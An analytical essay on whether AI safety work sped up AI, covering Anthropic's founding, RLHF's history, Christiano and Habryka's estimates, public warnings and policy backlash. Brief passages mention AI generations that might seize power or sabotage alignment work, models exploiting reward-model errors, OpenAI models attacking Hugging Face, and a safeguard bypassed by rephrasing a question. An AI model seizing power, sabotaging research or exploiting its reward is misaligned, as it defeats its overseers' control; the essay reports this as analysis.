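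Anthropic supported this with an example in its March 2023 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. It also generally did not publish work that would advance capabilities. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Anthropic had passed up a chance to be first. Ngo, who is otherwise harshly critical of the company, credits it for this.

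Anthropic later competed harder. A month after the statement, journalists obtained a document telling investors that the company planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any then available. In July 2023 it offered a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT, and in October 2024 it was the first to release a system that could operate a computer's browser. Ellen concedes that none of these products went far beyond what others had and that one could argue Anthropic had kept its word, but writes that "less reckless is still reckless". Ngo complains that Amodei never publicly set out his intention not to push capabilities forward, which left nothing definite to hold him to when the company changed course.

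A more awkward objection from Ngo is that Anthropic says it has to compete because others are building AI recklessly, but Amodei helped create that competition when he was racing on OpenAI's behalf. This does not refute the case for starting Anthropic, because OpenAI already existed in 2021, whoever was to blame for it, and the founders had to choose what to do next. Their choice should be compared with a world that had OpenAI and Google but no Anthropic, where the race might have gone on at much the same speed with one fewer cautious competitor. Judging the whole field means imagining a world without OpenAI too, and in that comparison the race that helps justify founding Anthropic counts against the field. A person could reasonably think that founding Anthropic was a good decision and that the movement that produced both companies did more harm than good.

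The accusers have even less evidence that the harm outweighed the benefit. Torres and Hao do not try to estimate how much the companies improved safety. Ellen addresses the question, and finds no safety progress at Anthropic large enough to justify the acceleration. But Ellen believes that nobody can ever control AGI well enough to make it safe. If that is true, no amount of safety research could make up for bringing AGI closer, and the verdict on Anthropic follows regardless of what its researchers did. A reader who thinks AGI can be made safe would still need to judge whether their research did more to make AI safe or to make it more capable.

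## Whether alignment research sped up AI

Even if other people would have founded companies like OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the alignment research done there may have brought advanced AI sooner. Critics most often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers who worried about AI developed RLHF for language models as a step towards safety, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT.

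### How RLHF works

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, but not the habit of answering questions. Someone who types "How do I boil an egg?" may get back "How do I poach an egg?", because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers usually teach the model to answer in three more steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning.
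2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people pick the ones they prefer. From these choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score.
3. The language model answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The scores have a precise meaning. For two answers, A and B, to the same request:

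chance that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted chance that a person chooses A over B is 73 per cent if A scores one point higher and 95 per cent if A scores three points higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, developers do not simply aim for the highest score, because the reward model makes mistakes and the language model would learn to exploit them. They aim for the highest value of:

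score of the answer − β × drift

Drift measures how far the language model has moved from the version that supervised fine-tuning produced. The developers choose the number β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to that version.

RLHF is useful for safety because most people can recognise an honest or considerate answer, even though nobody can write a formula for one. The same is true of a helpful answer, so a company that wants paying customers will collect much the same ratings as a researcher who wants a model to do what people intend.

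The method's weakness is that people can reward only what looks good to them. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he had always expected simple versions of it to run into trouble for this reason. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would take up the harder problem of training AI on tasks that humans cannot easily judge. In his own proposal, iterated amplification, people use AI assistants to split a hard question into parts they can check. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

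### From safety projects to chatbots

Christiano's first RLHF project, in 2017, taught AI systems simple behaviours in toy environments. He had considered using artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. An early attempt with language models that year did not look promising enough to pursue. Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

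Amodei was meanwhile pushing OpenAI to build larger models. Richard Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that Amodei justified GPT-2 and GPT-3 in large part by saying they would help alignment research. Amodei told Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that the team decided to make its models stronger because it had struggled to get them to follow instructions. Amodei later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips.

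ChatGPT grew out of two later projects. InstructGPT applied RLHF to GPT-3 so that it would follow instructions, and WebGPT let a GPT model browse the internet. John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the start, was working on WebGPT when Ngo arrived in 2021. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment research, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. The browsing was unreliable, but the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training worked. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

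DeepMind's most senior scientists expected AGI to come from agents that learn in simulated worlds and paid little attention to GPT-2. Mallaby credits Irving, who moved to DeepMind from OpenAI, with changing this. In 2020 Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which Ngo considers important for Google's later Gemini models. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, admitted he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy.

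In its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Anthropic set out to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and argued that alignment researchers had previously lacked capable, general models to study. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant in order to have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer. Anthropic next trained an assistant with RLHF, and then replaced many of the human ratings with AI ratings. Ngo says that RLHF was supposed to prepare for better methods of oversight, which mostly never came.

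He concludes that the work in OpenAI's RLHF papers differs very little from what a far-sighted person would have done if they wanted only to advance capabilities. That may well be true, but if safety and capabilities called for the same experiments, we cannot infer from those experiments which aim the researchers had, or whether the work made AI safer.

Ngo also doubts that people at DeepMind were sincere when they called language models a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, because they later applied reinforcement learning to those models. This seems too harsh. A person can reasonably be afraid of an agent that learns everything through reinforcement learning in a simulated world, and much less afraid of using it to adjust a model that has already learned from human writing. Sam Marks of Anthropic still thinks language models were the safer route, partly because today's models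 write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor.

### Corrections to Ngo's history

Readers corrected Ngo's essay on several points, and he accepted some of the corrections. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describes how language models improve as they get larger. One reader replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim. Ngo also corrected Mallaby, who had listed Christiano among the supporters of scaling up GPT-2. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported it.

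Another reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the AI companies, had praised an OpenAI paper on using RLHF to summarise text. Yudkowsky was pleased that the researchers had expected the method to break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

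Ngo suspects that many researchers chose work that brought them money and prestige, and found reasons for it afterwards. A commenter answered that Christiano had left OpenAI for a small group doing theoretical research, and that Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, had done the same. Ngo replied that people gain less from a prestigious job after a few years, so their leaving did not contradict his view. He may be right, but if both staying and leaving fit his explanation, career choices are poor evidence for it.

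Marks defended the decision to work on RLHF before anything more ambitious. He argued that if researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debate had helped or only the human ratings that came with it. This is a good scientific reason for starting with the simpler method, but it applies as much to a small experiment as to a product.

### Christiano and Habryka's estimates

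Christiano published his defence of RLHF in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, challenged it in the comments, and they tried to estimate how much RLHF had sped up AI. Their figures are quick guesses, made before anyone knew how large the AI boom would become, but their exchange is still the best attempt in the debate to put numbers on a claim that safety work backfired.

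Christiano thought that RLHF had little effect on what AI companies earned. In a footnote added much later to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These last two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

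Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's impact was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mainly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that impact to RLHF. Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable and asked how much Habryka thought people would invest in AI in total in 2023.

Habryka guessed $200–500 billion, including internal spending at companies such as Google. He thought this total could easily vary by 50 per cent from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. All products together would therefore account for $50–125 billion of variation. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20 per cent of this to be worth $10 billion, which he found plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

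Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting so broadly. Ten billion dollars is only 2–5 per cent of $200–500 billion, and he was happy to accept an increase of that size.

| Guesses from early 2023 | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion, counted broadly | About $10 billion |
| Share of all AI investment | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Effect of these dollars compared with average AI spending | No adjustment | 3–5 times as large |
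| How much sooner advanced AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano and Habryka agreed about the extra investment but disagreed about how much sooner it would bring AGI. Christiano thought that 2–5 per cent more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he put the total at one to four weeks. Habryka thought that much of the new money would go directly into building AGI, whereas most AI spending goes on applications. Multiplying one or two weeks by three to five to account for this gives three to ten weeks. Habryka's own estimate was higher because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race.

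The estimated number of weeks depends heavily on the guess about total investment. A commenter thought Habryka's figure was too high, because if four large companies each invested $50 billion, each would have to employ some 55,000 people on AI. If the true total was $100 billion, the same $10 billion would be a 10 per cent increase. At Christiano's conversion rate, that would bring AGI forward by four or five weeks instead of one or two.

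Christiano also complained that if every cause of the boom got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the shares would add up to far more than 100 per cent. This objection is weaker than it sounds. One participant pointed out that the variances of independent causes add up, but their typical sizes do not. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Credit can also overlap. If two founders could not have started a company without each other, each made the whole difference to whether it exists.

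Soon after the exchange, Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka said he had raised his estimate of its impact by half.

### Whether supervised training would have done as well

To attribute ChatGPT's success to RLHF, Habryka needed to show that OpenAI could not have made an equally successful chatbot without it. Christiano thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

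OpenAI sold access to two models that allow a rough comparison of training methods. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. The models may have differed in other ways, such as the text they were first trained on.

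A model can give only slightly better answers on average and still be much less likely to say something outrageous, which companies worry about a great deal. Habryka thought Microsoft had shown this in February 2023 with its Bing chatbot, Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies. Relying on the writer Gwern's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, he judged that the result was not a viable product. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, noting that Sydney kept repeating itself in a way that other models without RLHF did not.

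Ngo later cited a result from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Larger models cost more to run, so training that makes up for a hundredfold difference in size is valuable to a company. Ngo found it suspicious that Christiano did not discuss this result in his defence.

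The result is less decisive than it looks, partly because it is unclear which version of GPT-3 was tested. OpenAI's sentence refers only to GPT-3, but Ngo added in brackets that the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning. If it had, the comparison supports Habryka, because RLHF achieved something that imitation had not. If it was the ordinary GPT-3, the comparison shows that training a model to follow instructions helps a great deal, but not which part of the training was responsible. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, also told Ngo that the small model had probably learned the tastes of the particular people who rated it. Ngo at first said that this hardly affected his point, but when a reader pressed him, he conceded that it could shrink the hundredfold figure considerably.

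This evidence suggests that RLHF made chatbots easier to sell, probably more by preventing bad answers than by improving good ones. It does not show that ChatGPT would have failed without RLHF.

### Who else would have done it

In his 2023 post, Christiano said he had never doubted that someone would eventually develop RLHF. He argued that Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided working on RLHF if Christiano had forcefully warned him that it would help to commercialise AI. Anthropic was the only other company Habryka knew of that had its own RLHF system, and many of the same people worked there.

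Irving led DeepMind's Sparrow after starting OpenAI's RLHF work on language models, so Sparrow was not an independent case. By 2022, all three companies had chatbots of this kind, and people from one small circle had played a leading part in each. This supports Ngo's point that the most likely replacement for one alignment researcher was another. But it does not show that nobody outside the circle would have tried the same thing once language models were good enough to sell. Google had a large conversational model, LaMDA, by early 2022 and had trained it without RLHF, so it had good reason to look for improvements.

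One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, good or bad. Someone replied in the same discussion that the main effect of most research is to make things happen sooner. That is right, and it applies to harm as well as benefit.

Christiano expected that if ChatGPT had not shown the public how good language models were, GPT-4 would probably have done so. If he was right, ChatGPT made the public aware about 15 weeks sooner, since OpenAI released GPT-4 about 15 weeks after it. ChatGPT would have sped up AI by less than that, because research was continuing during those weeks anyway. Habryka's upper estimate of 16 weeks would then be hard to justify. But GPT-4 was also trained with RLHF, and it might have attracted less attention if 100 million people had not already been using a chatbot.

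These estimates all concern ChatGPT. Christiano thought the stronger charge was that people who cared about safety had helped to train large language models at all. A commenter on Ngo's essay guessed that the AI safety community had brought AI forward by two to four years at most. The commenter didn't derive that figure from anything, but it is at least 25 times Christiano's upper estimate for ChatGPT.

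The benefits are even harder to estimate. Christiano admitted that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar techniques to produce interesting results with models about 100 times smaller than they actually needed. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. This makes having RLHF early less valuable, which raises the offset ratio even if the acceleration was only a few weeks.

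On the other side, Marks argued that today's models could do far more damage if they were less inclined to avoid it, and that alignment research is part of the reason they avoid it. If companies would have had to fix harmful behavior anyway before selling their models, alignment research prevented less harm directly and also removed an obstacle that would have slowed the companies down.

### Safety tests that measure capabilities

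Marks doubts that anyone could do alignment research without helping companies, because many of the faults that customers notice are alignment problems. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study, tried to measure the overlap between safety and capabilities by comparing AI models' results on standard safety tests with their general capabilities. The title refers to presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

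One of the study's authors wrote in a comment on *What just happened?* that about half of the safety benchmarks they tried were highly correlated with general capabilities. These included benchmarks that measure how well a model satisfies human preferences, which is what RLHF trains it to do. A company could expect to do better on the correlated benchmarks simply by building a more capable model. The researchers therefore want anyone who proposes a safety benchmark to report how closely it tracks capabilities, instead of just arguing that it is relevant.

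The correlation is weak evidence that safety research accelerated AI. It shows that capable models score well, not that researchers make a model more capable when they improve its score. It is better evidence that part of the research's apparent benefit would have come anyway, because scores on half of the tests would probably have risen with capabilities even if nobody had worked on safety. A reader asked the authors whether they had data for the models of 2025 and 2026, but got no reply.

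### AI systems that do alignment research

The same dispute has returned over AI systems that do research. Ngo wrote in 2026 that Anthropic seemed to have spent the past year pushing hard to automate alignment research. A commenter said the company's written plan was to build automated researchers that help with fairly simple alignment tasks.

Marks described a more ambitious plan in which each generation of AI must not seize power and must help developers make the next generation safe. To help, it must be good at the work and not sabotage it. He argued that if the plan has any chance of success, small improvements in today's models matter a great deal, because they affect every later generation. Ngo replied that developers cannot reliably tell how close a model is to seizing power, so the plan could seem to be working until it failed.

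Ngo also expects automating alignment research to accelerate AI, because a system that is good at alignment research will be good at capabilities research too. He writes that if companies had automated alignment research a few years earlier, the automated researchers might well have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Supporters reply that the two kinds of research may need different skills in some situations, and that they are preparing for those situations. Ngo thinks people used the same kind of argument about marginal effects to justify RLHF.

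His worry is plausible. An agent that can propose a training method and test whether it improves a score can probably do the same with a score for programming or mathematics. Marks expects much of the important safety work to be harder to score, such as investigating an incident and writing an accurate report. Alignment researchers are looking for ways to train AI on such tasks. But companies also want AI that can do work nobody can grade automatically, and Ngo suspects that the lack of good grading may be the next big obstacle to more capable AI. If so, research that removes this obstacle will advance both safety and capabilities, as RLHF did.

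However, if AI systems are going to do most of the alignment research, as one commenter supposed, making them better researchers contributes directly to safety as well as to danger. Christiano's early work on RLHF helped a small number of people study alignment, whereas a good automated researcher could do the work of thousands. Both the benefit and the harm could therefore be much larger than they were in 2017, and we know very little about their ratio. Researchers could at least test how far the skills carry over by training a model to do better alignment research and then measuring how much better it had become at improving capabilities.

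### Ideas that nobody published

Any history of the field's influence will be biased, because it can include only what people did. If a safety researcher has an idea that would speed up AI and keeps quiet about it, historians will probably never hear of it.

Suppose 50 safety researchers each have an idea that would speed up AI, and 40 of them keep it to themselves. A historian will find ten publications that accelerated AI. The historian would find the same ten if only ten researchers had had such ideas and all had published. The published record alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the field was careful, as in the first case, or reckless, as in the second.

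The ten publications did the same harm in both cases, so the hidden ideas do not excuse them. But the hidden ideas matter when we ask what would have happened without the field. If the 50 researchers had taken ordinary jobs in AI, they might have published all 50 ideas. In that case, the field kept 40 of them out of circulation, at least for a while.

A few cases of researchers keeping their work quiet have become known. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, made its research secret by default because it feared speeding up AI. Another case involves chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by getting it to write out its reasoning first. According to Ngo, the pseudonymous researcher Janus knew about the technique more than a year before it became widespread, but did not publicise it widely. Another researcher recalled urging EleutherAI, a group that develops open models,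 to keep quiet about it too, but now doubts that this made a difference. Other people found the technique anyway, so silence delayed its spread by a year or two at most.

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken." At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed how language models were held back by having no space to think in, and how developers could make them better at acting on their own. These seemed to be easy ways of increasing capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them and went on with its theoretical work. Kulveit thinks its members might have become richer and more famous if they had pursued the ideas. Instead, the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026.

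Funders and employers can reward only what they can see, so over time the field will tend to grow around the people who publish. Kulveit saw the same problem in the field's choice of heroes. Many people admire Daniel Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI and publicly warning about the company. Someone with better foresight who had refused to join would have had trouble getting noticed.

Kulveit's account may be accurate, but claims like his are hard to check, since anyone can say they had a dangerous idea and kept it secret. One commenter suggested that researchers publish a hash of each idea, a short code computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the idea, but once someone else has published it, the researcher can release the original text and prove when it was written. Another commenter had considered doing this but gave up, because proving that an idea was any good would require writing it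 out in detail and perhaps running experiments, which is a lot of work for an idea one has decided not to use.

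## Whether warnings and the policies they prompted intensified the race

A researcher can keep a dangerous idea quiet, but anyone who wants companies or governments to act has to warn them in public. Critics say such warnings intensified the race between companies and between countries to build the most capable AI first. Warnings might do this by attracting investors and customers, or by convincing governments that they must not let a rival get ahead. The resulting policies might also provoke the industry, or China, into a reaction whose harm outweighs the policies' benefits.

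### Warnings as advertising

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on the dangers of AI called "The Adolescence of Technology". Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls the essay "a pitch deck too". If AI is the most consequential technology in history, investors have a reason to buy shares as well as a reason for caution. The claim that Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals is a moral one, but it also gives the company a commercial advantage.

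The New Republic says the timing was no coincidence, but its only evidence is that the deal followed the essay. Investors usually take longer than seventeen days to negotiate a deal of that size, so the talks had probably begun before the essay appeared. Anthropic's growth also gave them a more ordinary reason to invest. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $30 billion by April 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

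Other writers have made the same accusation. Richard Seymour wrote in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Kirsten Korosec, an editor at TechCrunch, was more careful in a discussion summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). She thought that many of the people giving warnings were sincere, but that the warnings still advertised how capable their models were, because people don't worry about losing control of a weak model. Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the industry's recent accidents did not look like publicity. When OpenAI's models attacked another company, Hugging Face, it gave the impression that OpenAI did not fully control its own systems.

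Investors were mostly indifferent to the warnings. In September 2026, after Anthropic staff had spoken publicly about AI destroying humanity, S&P analyst Naveen Sarma told Axios that investors did not care (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence emphasised how fast the companies' revenue was growing. The article also explains how danger could help sales. If AI is a serious threat, buying it is no longer optional, because companies and governments need it to defend themselves. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that talk of doom would instead lead the White House to take a share of the company.

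The argument about defensive spending is the most plausible version of the charge, but it is hard to separate the warning's effect on demand from the product's. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release a model called Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, because it could break into widely used operating systems and browsers. A bank that heard this had good reason to want the model, or something like it, to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers did. But the model was worth buying because it could find them, and Anthropic could have advertised that ability without mentioning any danger.

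Anthropic's initial public offering gave both sides some evidence. The company filed its prospectus in October 2026, weeks after Amodei had argued for slowing the most advanced AI (PBS News, *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Risks to investors took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). American law requires companies to disclose such risks, so these pages are not simply advertising. One listed risk was that Anthropic's position on safety would bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026).

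Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A critic could say the warnings helped Anthropic break the record, while a defender could point out that the market valued the company at $1.3 trillion, below the $2 trillion originally expected. But Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, mentions other reasons for the disappointment, including a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and an incoming Congress hostile to data centres. A single company's IPO cannot show what difference the warnings made.

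Companies that say much less about extinction, such as SpaceX and Meta, have also attracted enormous sums. Meta's executives long dismissed such fears while the company spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. So companies can raise this kind of money without warning of extinction, although a warning might still bring in more.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at the claim that talk of extinction increases investment and found "no evidence that it has". Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation because it could have caused both the investment and the worry. Risto Uuk is not a neutral judge, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The argument is sound, but the effect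 could still exist even though nobody has demonstrated it.

Warnings can change opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, at a Harvard event about the risk of extinction, the audience's median estimate of that risk if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Afterwards, 96 per cent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. However, these people had chosen to attend, and the survey did not measure whether they had become more willing to invest in AI companies. A researcher could test the claim that warnings work as advertising directly, by showing investors the same company's pitch with and without a warning and comparing how much they would invest. None of the critics cites such a test.

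### What followed the pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The signers included Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

No leading laboratory paused. Fortune (2023) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit organisation. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but included no call to stop any activity.

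Investment soared in the same year, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. But Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared, and Microsoft had announced a new investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI in January, so the letter cannot have caused either decision. It may have added to the excitement. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) lists the letter among events that encouraged exaggerated language about AI.

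Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, says that none of the executives who signed the call for a pause kept to it, and suggests that they had a different objective. In his view, politicians had been discussing existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the executives turned politicians' attention to future dangers that only the companies could claim to manage. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement about extinction and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

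This is a more serious charge than hypocrisy, but the Act's history counts somewhat against it. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. The version that became law in 2024 requires their developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Worry about extreme dangers may therefore have strengthened one part of the Act even if it weakened others. If rules against discrimination suffered, that is a real harm, but it is a side effect, because the people who feared extinction were trying to prevent something else.

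The same caution applies to crediting the letter with good outcomes. Within eight months of the letter, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Advocates had asked for measures like these, but ChatGPT had also made politicians much more interested in AI. The letter failed to bring about the pause it requested, so it cannot have caused the faster progress that some claim would follow a pause.

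### Landau-Taylor's argument about governments

Ben Landau-Taylor predicts that warnings will draw governments into the race. He writes that in the past hundred years, whenever the US government has become convinced that a new technology is powerful, it has driven research for military purposes. He therefore expects that if campaigners persuade the government that AI is too dangerous to leave to private companies, the same researchers will do the same work, most likely for the military, and regulation will not halt it. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* similarly argued that talk of doomsday fuels competition between nations.

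Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, whether their campaign might inspire people to speed up the research the movement feared. By his account, both already knew the argument and agreed that this was entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would be greater. This would count as a prediction, though we have only his later recollection of it. He admits that he and others wrongly expected a contest with foreign projects, like the space race, when the competition came from American companies seeking profit. His warning about governments again relies on a contest between countries, which was not what drove the race the first time.

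He also denies that delay would help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so the government would handle advanced AI less well in 2035 than in 2025. Defenders of AI safety reply that they mainly want time for technical research, which accumulates whether or not governments are competent. They also point out that many policy groups are asking for more safety research and more openness about how companies develop AI, not trying to stop it.

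Government money could even shift the balance of spending towards safety. Suppose the world spends $200 billion a year on making AI more capable and $100 million on making it safe. A government that added $1 billion to each would raise capabilities spending by 0.5 per cent and make safety spending eleven times as large. This works only if officials believe that AI is dangerous as well as powerful, and Landau-Taylor expects them to act on the belief that it is powerful and neglect the danger.

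Much of what the US government did next fits his expectation. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That July the administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", and the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. When Anthropic later asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

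It is much less clear that warnings caused this. China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in July 2017, and the Pentagon began using AI to analyse drone footage the same year, when few politicians anywhere were talking about extinction. Both governments had seen DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AI safety may be partly and indirectly responsible for that, since people worried about AI had helped to fund DeepMind. By 2025 officials could see from ChatGPT and its successors that AI mattered, so Vance hardly needed to learn it from people whose advice he was rejecting.

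The government has also not taken over the research. The four Pentagon contracts were together worth at most $800 million, less than 3 per cent of what Anthropic raised from private investors in February 2026 alone. Officials who want to win a race may still hold back a particular competitor. In June 2026 the federal government issued an order against Anthropic's model Fable. Fortune (2026) cited media reports that the trigger was an Amazon test in which researchers got information about software vulnerabilities from the model by rephrasing a question. The article suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model. This kind of restraint fits poorly with Landau-Taylor's history of military research, though the order seems to have come from concern about hacking, not extinction.

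### Industry money against regulation

Companies have spent heavily to prevent regulation, partly in response to laws that safety advocates supported. In August 2025 investors and AI executives, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on AI safety and was running for Congress.

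The industry's allies also tried to stop the states from passing such laws. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

This reaction is an offset, because it undoes some of what the advocates achieved. To call it a perverse effect, a critic would have to show that regulation is now weaker than if nobody had campaigned for it. That is difficult, because before 2025 no American state had a law requiring developers to plan for catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. If the industry got every such law repealed, the states would only be back where they started. A permanent federal ban would be worse, since it would prevent states from acting later, when the danger might be more obvious.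 Congress came close enough to seriously considering a ban that advocates should count it as a risk of their strategy, but it has not enacted one.

Some of the money has gone to supporters of regulation, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to one group in early 2026. In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) is suspicious of the company's motives. Lansing notes that it opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed a far weaker bill the next year. Anthropic had become more favourable to SB 1047 after the legislature amended it, but Lansing is right that the company has supported the laws it found easier to accept.

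Voters are also reacting against the industry. Politicians of both parties increasingly campaign against AI, according to Gizmodo, and protests have focused on the data centres that run it. If many voters are angry about electricity bills and jobs, AI companies would have had reasons to spend money on elections even without warnings of extinction.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China. Some critics argue that this, too, backfired, because Chinese developers who could not buy enough computing power had to learn to use less of it, and Chinese customers had to support domestic chipmakers. Their usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model, released in January 2025, rivalled OpenAI's best public models at a much lower price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure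 that May, though his company was losing sales because of them.

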